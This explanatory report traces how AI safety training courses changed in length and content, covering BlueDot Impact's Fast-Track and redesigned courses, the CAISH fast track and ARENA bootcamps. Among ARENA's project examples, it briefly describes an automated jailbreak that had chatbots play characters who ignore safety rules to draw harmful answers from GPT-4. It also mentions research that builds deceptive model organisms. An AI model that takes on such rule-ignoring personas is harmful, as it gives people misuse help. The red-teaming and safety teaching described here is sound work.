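The unit also has sixteen optional texts. If the Fast-Track session covered both human feedback and scalable oversight, participants had two hours to prepare for it, including the exercises. They could have learned what the techniques are, but would have had little time to compare them or read the original papers.

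The Fast-Track left out the session on robustness, unlearning and control, which had been in the longer course for only six months. BlueDot Impact considered robustness and unlearning important for preventing catastrophic misuse as well as loss of control. Without that session, the Fast-Track, which opened with "Losing control to AI", included little about people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

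Technical governance, the study of how to measure and reduce the risks of releasing a model, may have been left out of both Fast-Track courses. The Alignment Fast-Track had no session on it, and BlueDot told applicants for the Governance Fast-Track to look to the alignment courses for technical research. But the governance course covered AI companies' own policies, and might have included some technical governance there.

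The longer course had gaps of its own. In a guide for people on the October round, BlueDot Impact admitted that eight part-time weeks could not cover the whole field and introduced several areas it had left out. One was agent foundations, which participants in early 2023 had been able to study for a week. Another was cooperative AI, which is about how systems belonging to different people might interact, and about preventing them from escalating conflicts. BlueDot had also omitted research on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately build a deceptive model in a safe setting to find out how deception arises. Others were:

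- developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure changes during training;
- shard theory, which treats a trained system as a collection of drives that different situations activate, much as hunger leads a person to stop work for lunch;
- technical work on which values an AI system should have;
- ways of training a system to copy people, or to infer their goals from what they do.

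Most of these areas are small or highly theoretical, and a beginner can do without them. The Fast-Track cut more of the field's main topics.

Adding up the parts of each course gives somewhat different totals from BlueDot's round figures:

| | October 2024 part-time course | Alignment Fast-Track |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar length | 12 weeks | 5 days |
| Readings and exercises | 16 to 24 hours | 10 hours |
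| Live discussion | 16 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Project | about 20 hours | none |
| Total | 52 to 60 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Certificate | six of eight discussions, and a project | all five discussions, with the required readings and exercises |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Fast-Track, because BlueDot expected people to take the introductory course first. The two courses together took 36 hours, about the same as the 32 to 40 hours of reading and discussion in the longer course. But half of the 36 hours went to the general introduction, so someone who took both still spent only seven hours on methods.

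### An article in place of a project

Fast-Track participants read about and discussed alignment but produced no work of their own. BlueDot Impact partly addressed this with its *Writing Intensive*, which began on 3 March 2025, the Monday after the last Fast-Tracks. In it, people who had completed at least one of BlueDot's AI safety courses wrote and published an article about something they had learned. The advert welcomed people who had no idea what to write about.

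The format was the same as before. Each day for five days, participants did two hours of independent work and spent an hour and a half in discussion with about five other people. An experienced writer led the discussions, in which participants gave each other feedback. An AI safety expert also commented on each article submitted by the deadline. BlueDot Impact scheduled four rounds in March and advertised 20 places in each.

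The Writing Intensive had some of the features that seemed to help in the June 2024 round: a deadline, a group that expected progress and a clear idea of what to produce. However, participants had to sign up for it as a new course, with a new group. Jones had feared that BlueDot would lose projects under this arrangement.

The Writing Intensive replaced only part of the project phase. In the October course, people could choose any kind of project, including a small experiment, and spend as long on it as they liked. BlueDot grouped people with similar projects and gave them a week between meetings to act on what they heard. In the Writing Intensive they had a day, and they always produced an article. As BlueDot pointed out, explaining an idea is a good way to test whether one understands it, but people learn little from it about whether they would enjoy running experiments. An article about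 course material might also have failed Jones's 2024 standard for projects, which required new work that was useful to others.

With the Writing Intensive, BlueDot had rebuilt something close to the three-part structure Jones had proposed. Someone who took all three parts on alignment would spend 53.5 hours over three weeks, almost as many as on the twelve-week course. How much the shorter format reduced people's workload therefore depended on how many stopped after the first or second week.

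### A filter halfway through

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), based in the city where BlueDot's courses began, also offered a fast track in early 2025. Its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* met in person over six weeks. CAISH asked participants for three to five hours a week, including social events. The total of 18 to 30 hours was similar to the workload of one or two of BlueDot's five-day courses, but spread out at the pace of the old reading groups.

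Participants started with one to three introductory workshops on the main ideas of AI safety. They then chose from workshops and lectures by academics and other professionals. Some of these involved programming in Python and others were about policy, and people could specialise in either. They had to attend at least four to complete the programme.

CAISH decided after the first stage who could continue to the second. Participants had to attend the introductory workshops and complete the assignments satisfactorily, and CAISH warned applicants that some people would not advance. BlueDot instead selected participants from application forms before a course began, and required only that people on a Fast-Track had taken the introduction or knew the equivalent.

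CAISH thus put into practice Jones's idea of using an introduction to help choose participants. It could admit people with no background in AI at little risk, since a mistake would waste only one place in a few workshops, and it could reserve outside experts' time for those who had done the work. The arrangement was less attractive for participants, who might plan several weeks around a programme and then lose their place partway through. CAISH did not say how many people it expected to turn away or what counted as satisfactory.

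The design was also hard to offer to many people, because someone had to assess the assignments and nearly everyone had to live in Cambridge or be able to travel there from London. Participants chose their own workshops, so two people could complete the programme with little in common beyond the introduction. One might have written code to examine a neural network while the other discussed export controls on computer chips.

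## BlueDot's redesigned courses, from mid-2025

By mid-2025 BlueDot Impact had decided to replace its five-day courses with a larger set. To plan the new courses, it interviewed more than 50 experts on AI safety. Staff asked how soon AI might become capable enough to pose major risks, and how costly it would be to keep such systems under control. They also asked how quickly advanced capabilities would spread to people who might misuse them, whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

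The experts' advice depended on what worried them most. At one extreme, those concerned about misuse wanted governments to control the training and deployment of AI centrally. At the other, those concerned about concentrated power wanted to leave training decentralised and make society more resilient. BlueDot avoided choosing between them by adopting defence in depth, the principle of having several independent safeguards so that others still hold when one fails. It sorted most work on AI safety into five layers:

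- preventing the training of unacceptably dangerous models, for example through regulation, treaties and control over computing power;
- detecting what models can do before they cause harm;
- constraining dangerous models, through alignment, control and resistance to misuse;
- withstanding attacks, through biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis response;
- adapting to the changes that advanced AI brings, for example through economic policy.

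Most of the methods in the October 2024 alignment course fall under detecting and constraining. BlueDot now also wanted to train treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders and economists. The framework covers all of these roles, but it works only if its layers are independent. A government slow to accept evidence of danger, for instance, might fail both to regulate training and to prepare for an attack.

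BlueDot planned courses at three levels. The first was The Future of AI, a two-hour course that anyone could work through alone. The second had four tracks: AGI strategy, AI governance, technical AI safety and "defensive engineering", for people who would build resilient infrastructure and emergency systems. The third would be intensive programmes on particular problems. BlueDot intended to open the second level first and the rest over the following year. It planned to hire specialists to run the tracks. They would identify what the field lacked, recruit people, teach them and help them find jobs.

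BlueDot carried out most of the second level. In November 2026 it was taking applications for AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity, but not for Defensive Engineering. For people who wanted to go further, it had a project course, grants and in-person programmes, but it listed no advanced online courses.

### What o3 explains

BlueDot Impact traced the redesign to December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. BlueDot said o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning had surprised even experts. BlueDot then reviewed its courses and concluded that they "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

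This may explain why BlueDot rebuilt the curriculum, but it cannot explain why it first shortened its courses. Applications for the first five-day course closed on 28 November 2024, before OpenAI announced o3. Jones had already proposed splitting the courses in September, for other reasons. BlueDot did cite the speed of AI progress when it launched the five-day course, so it already felt some urgency, which o3 probably increased.

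BlueDot Impact thought its courses covered too little, and its redesign added hours. It did not claim that o3 had led it to shorten anything. Its *AGI Strategy* course, where most people now start, takes 25 hours, while the first five-day courses on AI safety took about 18.

### AGI Strategy

BlueDot offers AGI Strategy over five days, at five hours a day, or over five weeks, at five hours a week. Each session consists of three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about eight others. Sessions are an hour and a half longer than in the first five-day courses. The groups are also larger, so 24 participants now need three facilitators instead of four, which helps with the shortage of facilitators.

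In December 2024, BlueDot Impact told applicants that they could fit a five-day course around a full-time job. It now recommends the five-day version to people who can clear a week and the five-week version to everyone else. It describes the two as "Same content, different pace" and says both "end in the same place". The hours and materials are the same, but BlueDot gives no figures to show that participants get the same results. Comparing the two groups would not settle the question, because people choose their own pace, and those who can take a week off may already be closer to changing careers.

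The syllabus starts with BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*, a unit in which participants consider what future they want. They then study what drives AI progress and whether it might accelerate, perhaps through an "intelligence explosion", where AI systems speed up the development of better ones.

In the third unit participants survey the ways AI could cause great harm, decide which deserve priority, and choose from four to study more closely. Li-Lian Ang, who was BlueDot's first hire, described all four on her own blog in August 2026:

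- concentration of power, in which whoever controls the best AI systems gains a lasting economic and military advantage;
- gradual disempowerment, in which economies and governments stop serving people because they no longer depend on people's work, votes or taxes;
- catastrophic pandemics, if AI makes biological weapons easier to build;
- collapse of critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and food systems, under AI-assisted cyberattacks.

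The first session of the Alignment Fast-Track had losing control of an AI system as its title. In Ang's account, this is one possible cause of a pandemic or an infrastructure attack rather than a separate option, since a misaligned system might act on its own. AGI Strategy is therefore about what could happen to society, whereas the older alignment course began with what could go wrong inside an AI system.

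The fourth unit covers three of the five layers of defence from the 2025 plan: preventing, constraining and withstanding. BlueDot allows 110 minutes of preparation for all three, which is enough to learn what kinds of work exist but not to assess any of them in detail. In the last unit, participants choose a focus, spend an hour exploring it and then spend 70 minutes planning how they will contribute. They can also write up the plan as a one-page document.

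Each of the last four units has between two and a quarter and three hours of planned preparation, so the advertised workload looks accurate. Participants on the five-day version write their plans four days after starting the course, while those on the five-week version have had a month to talk to people in the field or change their minds.

### Technical safety and governance

The Technical AI Safety course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. BlueDot Impact aims it at researchers, engineers and people early in technical careers. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first but does not require it. Applicants should know roughly how developers train language models, and BlueDot refers those who don't to AI Foundations, a two-hour course they can take on their own.

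BlueDot Impact titles the first four units "The technical challenge with AI", "Training safer models", "Detecting danger" and "Understanding AI". In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who took the course describes the other two as covering harm minimisation and how to start contributing. Four of the six units seem to cover methods for making AI systems safer or measuring their risks. At four to five hours a unit, participants spend 16 to 20 hours on these methods, compared with seven on the Fast-Track and 20 to 25 on the longer course of October 2024. The redesign therefore restored most of the hours BlueDot had cut.

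The balance among the methods has changed since 2023, when no unit was devoted to testing models. For "Detecting danger", participants spend an hour and 40 minutes on evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it would do it. They then spend an hour studying how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its own models. The engineer came away with "at least a working map" of research directions, threat models and approaches to evaluation. The unit on interpretability had changed what the engineer was working on.

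The governance course has grown since its redesign. A BlueDot Impact course summary that was still online in July 2026 gave its workload as 25 hours. By November, the course, *Frontier AI Governance*, took around 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of the current course's six units has four to five hours of readings and exercises and a two-hour discussion, for a total of 36 to 42 hours, which is consistent with the larger figure. Both figures therefore appear to have been correct when published.

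BlueDot relaxed the entry requirements over the same period. In April 2026 it required applicants to have taken AGI Strategy or have an equivalent background. By July it only recommended AGI Strategy, and by November it told applicants they needed no previous BlueDot course. Someone who had to take both courses in April would have spent 50 hours on them, while the governance course alone now takes 40. BlueDot may have moved some of the general background into the longer version of the governance course.

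The longer course draws mostly on American examples, with others from the UK, the European Union, China and international negotiations. Participants on the six-day version study for six or seven hours a day, and in total do about as much reading and discussion as participants in the October 2024 alignment course did in eight weeks.

### The Project Sprint

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* replaces the project phase of the older alignment course. Participants spend 25 hours on a project, meet an expert and about eight others for an hour each week, and publish a write-up. BlueDot gave the workload as 30 hours in its July summary. Participants in the January 2026 round had five weeks, and BlueDot does not advertise an intensive version. Experiments can go wrong or take days to run, so a project is harder to compress than a reading list.

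Participants can start from an existing paper or piece of research code and extend or improve it, which should make projects more manageable for beginners than they were in March 2024. For example, past participants have repeated other researchers' experiments or fixed bugs in a software library for interpretability research.

Two of the best projects from January, which BlueDot Impact published on its blog, give an idea of the scale. Ivan Wiryadi started from earlier work on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in this case to detect high-stakes conversations. The probes had not been trained on Indonesian, so he translated the test conversations into it and ran the probes again. The average score on one model fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. He noted that the probes lost much more accuracy when moved from artificial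 conversations to realistic ones.

Tristan von Busch studied a model that works through a problem internally without writing out its steps. He adapted an existing method for decoding those steps and found that the model sometimes moved from a wrong answer to the right one. Both projects are small extensions of published work, and each has a clear result. BlueDot had picked them out, so typical projects were probably weaker.

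The Sprint is a separate course with its own application. Jones had feared that this arrangement would reduce the number of projects. BlueDot gives priority to graduates of Technical AI Safety and expects applicants to be comfortable writing code. It suggests that others write something instead, such as an article reflecting on an earlier course.

### Shorter steps and a longer route

Someone who takes AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and the Sprint now spends 80 hours on them, or 85 if the Sprint takes the 30 hours that BlueDot listed in July. The table compares this route with the older alignment courses, using BlueDot's advertised hours.

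| | Early 2023 | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General strategy course | none | none | 25 hours |
| Reading and discussion on technical safety | 32 hours | 40 hours | 30 hours |
| Project | 16 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours |
| Total | 48 hours | 60 hours | 80 hours |
| Calendar length, part-time | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | about 16 weeks, plus any gaps |

The whole route therefore takes two-thirds more hours than the 2023 course, and about a month longer for people who study part-time. Someone who took both intensive courses back to back could finish in about seven weeks, including five on the project.

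However, each step is shorter. A participant can stop after 25 hours with a certificate, without doing a project. An engineer who already knows the arguments about AI risk can skip AGI Strategy and take the other two courses in 55 hours, slightly less than the older course. The redesign therefore lets people commit to less at once, though the full training involves more work than before.

Even the full route is shorter than Ang thinks some newcomers need. For people whose skills fit neither research nor policy, and who lack deep expertise or knowledge of the field, she suggests starting with about 100 hours of "deep engagement", which includes understanding the problem, the obstacles to progress and the organisations involved. By her estimate, AGI Strategy would provide a quarter of that time, and the rest would have to come from further courses, events or independent reading.

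### Agent foundations and other omissions

Because the general introduction has its own course, BlueDot could remove some material from the technical one. Governance, a unit in the 2023 alignment syllabus, now has its own course, and projects are no longer required. BlueDot still lists scalable oversight among the main subjects of Technical AI Safety, but goal misgeneralisation no longer seems to have its own unit and may now be part of the opening unit on the technical challenge.

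BlueDot removed agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems behave. One organiser, who had previously run his own courses, noticed this and was tempted to create a separate course on conceptual alignment. He wanted to teach people who already knew the basics and hold two discussions a week, so that they had more time to try out their ideas.

BlueDot Impact dropped agent foundations before it shortened its alignment course. *Agent foundations* (2023) was the eighth of nine units, and BlueDot had removed the subject by October 2024, when the course still lasted twelve weeks.

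In its guide for that October round, BlueDot Impact gave one of the better arguments for keeping the subject. It acknowledged that developers may not keep building AI from today's neural networks, and that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. Theoretical research might help with both problems, and a course about current models would leave students less prepared if the technology changed.

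The organiser nevertheless thought that BlueDot had made a reasonable decision. If advanced AI arrives soon, theory that may take many years to produce results is less urgent, and he doubted that most beginners gained much from one week of it. Some would probably wonder why they had to learn it. His objection was that people who did want to study the subject had nowhere suitable to do so, and a longer introductory course would not have solved that unless BlueDot had also changed its priorities.

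### Getting in

BlueDot has started new rounds every month since 2025. The older courses started much less often, while the Fast-Tracks ran almost weekly.

Places on BlueDot Impact's courses have become harder to get than one might expect from the number of rounds. In April 2026 BlueDot was rejecting more than half of applications to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to the governance course. Many of the rejected governance applicants had wanted something else, such as help complying with regulations or a course on bias in current systems. BlueDot said it looked for people who were already acting on their interest by writing, building things or talking to people in the field. It also asked applicants to consider whether they would act on the course within six months.

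The rejection rates show that BlueDot has become more selective, but not whether it has become better at judging applications since 2024, when Jones found its ratings of little use.

Beginners can still take The Future of AI without applying. In April 2026, BlueDot was sending people who were completely new to AI safety to the two-hour course, but in November it was sending them to a free 90-minute one. The shorter course may be a trimmed version of The Future of AI or a replacement for it. The readings for AGI Strategy are also free online, so rejected applicants mainly miss out on the discussions, the facilitator and the community.

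### Help after the course

The older courses introduced participants to others in the field and then largely left them to find their own next step. BlueDot Impact now looks for promising people during its technical course and introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leaders. This may help explain why its courses can be shorter, since a 30-hour course needs to achieve less if staff keep helping people afterwards. It also makes the effect of teaching harder to separate from the effect of contacts and money.

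By mid-April 2026 BlueDot Impact had made 77 "rapid grants", worth just over $50,000 in total, mostly to participants and facilitators doing technical research. They typically received a few hundred dollars for computing power or access to AI models. BlueDot described six larger grants that add up to $26,000, about half of the total. These included $4,800 for meetups across Poland, $3,000 for someone to lead a weekly reading group on evaluations, and $8,000 for a person who left a start-up programme to test an idea for an AI safety company.

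BlueDot then raised the limit on rapid grants to $10,000, and to $20,000 by November. It also offers between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field, start a new project or organisation, or produce journalism and other media. A grant of that size could pay for months of full-time study or work, which no introductory course provides.

Some of this support is aimed at founders. BlueDot launched its AGI Strategy course with a $1 million fund, and within about two months the course had attracted 15 people who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. BlueDot argued that more people wanted to work on AI safety than existing organisations could employ, so the field needed new organisations as well as recruits.

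BlueDot Impact first tested this idea in the autumn of 2025, when seven people spent five days at its office. It had invited them to an in-person version of AGI Strategy, but on the first day staff decided to run something closer to an incubator, with the goal of finding at least one pair of co-founders. By Friday the group had produced six documents, each setting out a problem and a possible solution, on subjects ranging from data centre security to crisis simulations.

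In a review the following week, BlueDot was still deciding whether it had met its goal, although it had realised on the first day that none of the participants would start something together. Some participants found the change of plan disorienting, and staff left too little time to work out how to carry out the ideas. Staff also put technical people, policy specialists and generalists in one group, which made it hard to go into depth. For the next trial, in November 2025, BlueDot planned to interview applicants, concentrate on one kind of venture and finish with presentations to outside experts. It would choose most participants from AGI Strategy, so the introductory course also served to screen people for the incubator.

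BlueDot Impact's Context Week, held in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026, was a four-day residential programme with less emphasis on start-ups. Its 24 participants included newcomers and people already in the field. They read primary sources, argued for positions staff assigned them, and drafted memos about their career options. Much of this resembles AGI Strategy, but participants could also talk one to one with practitioners and get comments on their plans. Ang has suggested that a structured course may be best for newcomers, and an intensive in-person one for people with more background. If so, a mixed group is hard to serve well.

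### Growth

When BlueDot Impact merged its course websites, it said it had trained 3,500 people from 110 countries. The figure was about 5,000 when it published its plan in 2025, and in November 2026 it reported more than 10,000. About half of these people therefore took a course after BlueDot announced the redesign.

However, the figure exaggerates the growth in teaching. BlueDot counts people who have taken a course but may not have finished it. Someone counted in early 2023 had also signed up for 48 hours and a project, while someone counted today may have signed up for 25 hours and no project.

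BlueDot's budget and staff grew faster still. By late 2025 it had raised $34 million and had a team of five, about as many as in early 2024. A year later it had raised $71 million and had 20 staff, most of them in London or at its new headquarters in San Francisco. It planned to have 50 within another year. Its grants had grown from $130,000 in the first months of the founders' fund to $12.6 million across all its programmes.

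In late 2025, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the world needed 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. If everyone BlueDot has ever taught worked in the field, they would make up about a tenth of the 100,000.

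## Full-time engineering bootcamps and their shorter versions

Bootcamps are full-time courses that use practical exercises to teach people to write the code for safety experiments. BlueDot's reading courses did not teach programming. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) in London had run eight bootcamps by June 2026 and had published detailed reports on most of them. ARENA shortened its course before BlueDot shortened its own, and later lengthened it again.

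### How a bootcamp works

In its call for applicants to the 2023 round, ARENA described weekdays of roughly nine to five, with a short reading in the morning and then programming exercises in pairs. Typically one partner types while the other checks the code and suggests the next step, and they swap from time to time. Later rounds start the day with a lecture. Teaching assistants stay in the room, and by 2026 participants could call one over through the chat program Slack. Each evening ARENA asks participants how the day's pairing went, and it uses an algorithm to match them with people they work well with.

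Since 2024 the course has taken place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that also houses research groups, fellowships and BlueDot. Participants eat with the people who work there, and after the summer 2026 round many told ARENA they had learnt most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. A newcomer at LISA may sit near a researcher for a month, while BlueDot tries to provide such contact through a weekly video call.

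The bootcamps also take many more hours. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 round, says they wanted participants to have at least 240 hours to think about alignment and build their skills, which is five times the workload of BlueDot's early 2023 course. A current five-week round takes about 200 hours, compared with 80 for BlueDot's general course, technical course and project combined.

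ARENA reported average daily attendance of 96% in spring 2025, and only one of the 27 people who started the summer 2026 round left early. These figures are weak evidence that full-time courses retain people better than part-time ones, because ARENA's participants had passed a programming test and an interview, travelled to London and arranged weeks away from other work. ARENA also paid for their travel, meals and accommodation.

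### From MLAB to ARENA

ARENA descends from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created. Other groups taught versions of MLAB's curriculum as WMLB and CamLAB. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, attended MLAB's second round. In a comment below his 2023 report, he wrote that he quit his job afterwards to work on alignment full-time, although he was not yet ready to apply for full-time positions. He credited the motivation and the people he met as well as the skills.

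O'Rourke and McDougall based ARENA's curriculum on MLAB and Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum. ARENA's first week stayed close to MLAB's, but ARENA ran longer, which left more time for difficult material and for projects.

The first round, in about 2022, had five full-time participants. McDougall later reported that all five had gone on to do work he was excited about, including internships, interpretability research and independent projects. The group was too small to support strong conclusions about the course, and McDougall was judging his own students, but the result encouraged him to continue.

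### What participants learn to build

The current course has five week-long chapters. In the optional first week, participants learn the basics of neural networks and of PyTorch, the software library they use to build them. They write code for training a network and for backpropagation, which calculates how each number inside a network contributed to its error.

The next chapter covers transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and interpretability. Its best-known exercise is to build a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Participants write the parts of the program themselves:

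1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. It also adds numbers that mark the token's position.
2. In a step called attention, the program updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it. In "Tom missed the bus, so he", for example, attention can carry information from "Tom" to "he".
3. A small neural network then processes each token's numbers separately. The program repeats the second and third steps several times, in a stack of layers.
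4. At the end, the program converts the last token's numbers into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

At first these probabilities are useless, because the numbers inside the model are random. To train it, participants run it on real text and measure its error on each token as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1%, about 0.7 at 50%, and zero at 100%. Participants then use backpropagation to find which way to adjust each number in the model to reduce the error slightly. After many adjustments, the model can produce text. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

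One participant in 2026 said the day spent on GPT-2 felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours". Participants that summer rated their confidence in building a simple one-layer transformer at 6.6 out of 10 before the course and 9.2 after it. The starting figure suggests many could already have made a fair attempt.

After building a model, participants study how one works internally. One exercise uses sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which GPT-2 can correctly complete with "Anna". Participants trace which attention components produce the answer, for instance by replacing a component's activity with its activity on a different sentence and checking whether the prediction changes. Reading courses teach people that researchers do this, while ARENA participants do it themselves and see how often a plausible explanation fails.

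The third chapter covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Participants start with simple games and control problems. They build one program that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another that adjusts its behaviour directly, in small steps. They then apply the second method to a language model, as developers do when they train chatbots on human feedback. In 2026 ARENA added training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems.

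In the fourth chapter, participants test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They choose a harm that worries them, write multiple-choice questions that might reveal it, and run the questions on current models with software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They also build agents, systems in which a language model can use tools and take several steps towards a goal, because some abilities only appear in agents.

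Participants spend the last week on a project. In 2023, when they had about six days, one group automated a way of getting chatbots to play characters who ignore safety rules. The method drew harmful answers from GPT-4 and two other models across 43 categories of misuse. Another project investigated how a maze-solving network learns the wrong goal. O'Rourke and McDougall chose these two projects, which both had outside mentors, as especially impressive examples. Nearly half of the participants were still working on their projects when the report came out.

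### From six weeks to four, then five

ARENA's length has changed twice since 2023:

| Round | Dates | Length | Compulsory part | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 22 May to 30 June 2023 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | at least 16 |
| 3.0 | 8 January to 2 February 2024 | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 11 |
| 4.0 | 2 September to 4 October 2024 | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 33 |
| 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May 2025 | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 28 |
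| 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 27 |
| 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 29 |
| 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 26 |

The figure for ARENA 2.0 is the number of people who answered the final survey, and the figure for 8.0 leaves out the person who left. The dates for 3.0 come from the call for applicants. ARENA also mentioned a 1 January start there, but only the later start date fits a four-week course. ARENA scheduled a ninth round, also five weeks long, for October and November 2026.

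The working days in each chapter show what ARENA cut to get from six weeks to four, and what it added afterwards:

| Chapter | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 | 5, optional | 5, optional |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Training at scale | 4 | none | none |
| Evaluations | none | none | 5 |
| Project | 6 | 5 | 5 |
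| Total | 30 | 20 | 25 |

The only chapter ARENA dropped was training at scale, which taught people to spread the training of a large model over many processors. Participants in ARENA 2.0 gave its structure a median rating of 5 out of 10, the lowest of any chapter. They also thought they would have struggled to learn the material without ARENA, so the chapter may have been more useful than its rating suggests. ARENA moved the most important parts into other chapters. It also replaced the open-ended project with replicating a published paper, but went back to projects in the next round.

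ARENA gave no reason when it announced the shorter course, but cost was probably a factor. O'Rourke and McDougall had called the 2023 round quite expensive and thought ARENA could keep most of its value on a much smaller budget. ARENA planned a stipend of $3,000 to $4,500 per person for that round. In 2024 it offered no stipend, only help with housing and travel. Neither the report nor the call gave AI progress as a reason for a shorter course.

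In the same round, ARENA began letting people skip the first week if they wished to and staff were confident that they knew the material. Before the 2023 round, someone who had already taken WMLB asked where to join, and McDougall suggested starting partway through the second week because the first overlapped so much with WMLB. Jones later described the same problem of repeated material at BlueDot.

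Most ARENA participants attend the first week. Over rounds 4.0 to 8.0, about 25 of 144 skipped it, and only two did so in the latest round. ARENA now discourages skipping. In its call for the ninth round, it allowed this only for people who could not otherwise attend the programme, and it recommended the week even to those who already knew the subject.

The evaluations chapter, which ARENA added in September 2024, brought the course back up to five weeks. ARENA said it chose the subject because jobs testing models for AI companies and governments were increasing rapidly, badly designed tests can mislead in many ways, and it knew of no good teaching material on the subject. The longer course was in its third week when Jones proposed splitting BlueDot's courses into shorter ones. Jones wanted to make it easier for people to start a course, while ARENA already had about ten applicants for every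 place and wanted to teach participants more.

Participants have mostly agreed with the longer format. In ARENA 5.0, two of 28 found the course too short and two found it too long. In 6.0, eight of 27 found it too short and one found it too long. Those who found it too short wanted two weeks on interpretability and more time for projects. Five found it too short and one too long in 7.0, and six found it too short and none too long in 8.0. However, people who found five weeks unappealing or impossible would not have applied, so these answers cannot show what length would suit everyone who might benefit.

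The course has also become denser. Before 8.0, ARENA made what it called its biggest ever expansion of the material, including a chapter on "alignment science" with five sets of exercises that take one or two days each, but the course stayed at five weeks. Around ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed, and some said they or others got only about halfway through the material for the interpretability week. Participants choose among the exercises and don't need to finish them all, so two graduates may now have covered quite different material.

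### Two-week versions and residential camps

After ARENA 4.0, several participants told ARENA that the application timetable had made it difficult to arrange five weeks off work. ARENA responded by giving more notice, increasing the time between the application deadline and the first day from six weeks for 4.0 to eleven weeks for 8.0. BlueDot, by contrast, had cut the same wait to four days for its first five-day course.

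Another solution is a shorter bootcamp. ARBOx, in Oxford, teaches a compressed version of ARENA's syllabus in two weeks, which many employees could take as annual leave. ML4Good runs residential camps. O'Rourke and McDougall reported in 2023 that ML4Good had asked to use parts of ARENA's material for a camp, and that organisers in other parts of Europe and in Southeast Asia were also interested. ARENA's exercises are free online, so a new bootcamp doesn't have to write its own.

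ARENA's full course takes 25 days, and a two-week version has only ten. An organiser can drop the first chapter by admitting only people with a good grasp of neural networks, and can save another week by dropping the project, which leaves fifteen days of teaching. The evaluations chapter is the obvious last cut. In every round from 4.0 to 8.0, participants thought they could have learnt it alone in less than two weeks, compared with between two and four weeks for interpretability and about three for reinforcement learning.

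Without that chapter, the rest would in theory fit into ten days. But many ARENA participants already find the interpretability week too fast, even though they have passed a demanding selection process. A two-week course for less experienced people would have to cover less of each subject. Participants would also miss the skills that ARENA added because employers wanted them, and the week in which people find out whether they like doing research.

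In November 2023 ARENA advertised a lighter, online version of its London course, which would run alongside it on BlueDot's platform in January 2024. The online version would be full-time and just as long, but ARENA expected participants to complete fewer exercises. It planned to mark which ones they could skip and to make the exercises less dependent on each other, so that someone who missed a day could catch up. ARENA expected 20 to 40 people to take part online, compared with 10 to 15 in London.

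### Who gets into ARENA

Applicants to ARENA fill in a form, take a programming test and have an interview. ARENA looks for people who have technical ability, especially in Python, and who are likely to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general.

| Round | Applicants | Offers | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | about 350 | at least 33 | 33 |
| 5.0 | about 350 | 33 | 28 |
| 6.0 | about 280 | 31 | 27 |
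| 7.0 | about 370 | 34, plus 4 from earlier rounds | 29 |
| 8.0 | 571 | 35 | 26 |

The number of offers for ARENA 8.0 is uncertain. ARENA reports 30 in its summary but 35 later in the text, where it adds that eight of those people could not come. The larger figure, minus those eight, matches the 27 people who started. If ARENA made 35 offers, about 6% of applicants received one, compared with 11% in the 6.0 round.

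The people admitted to ARENA are rarely beginners. In ARENA 4.0, ten of the 33 participants had worked as software engineers for more than four years. In 5.0, ARENA counted eight alignment researchers among the 28 participants. In 8.0, twelve of the 26 had or were studying for a doctorate, and eight came from jobs, fellowships or independent research in AI safety. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". It is better suited to someone who has finished BlueDot's technical course than to someone choosing between that course and ARENA. Its graduates' careers are therefore little guide to what a bootcamp would do for a typical newcomer.

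### How participants rate their skills

From 5.0 onwards, ARENA asked participants to rate their skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last. The table gives the averages:

| Subject | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 5.0 to 7.4 | 5.1 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
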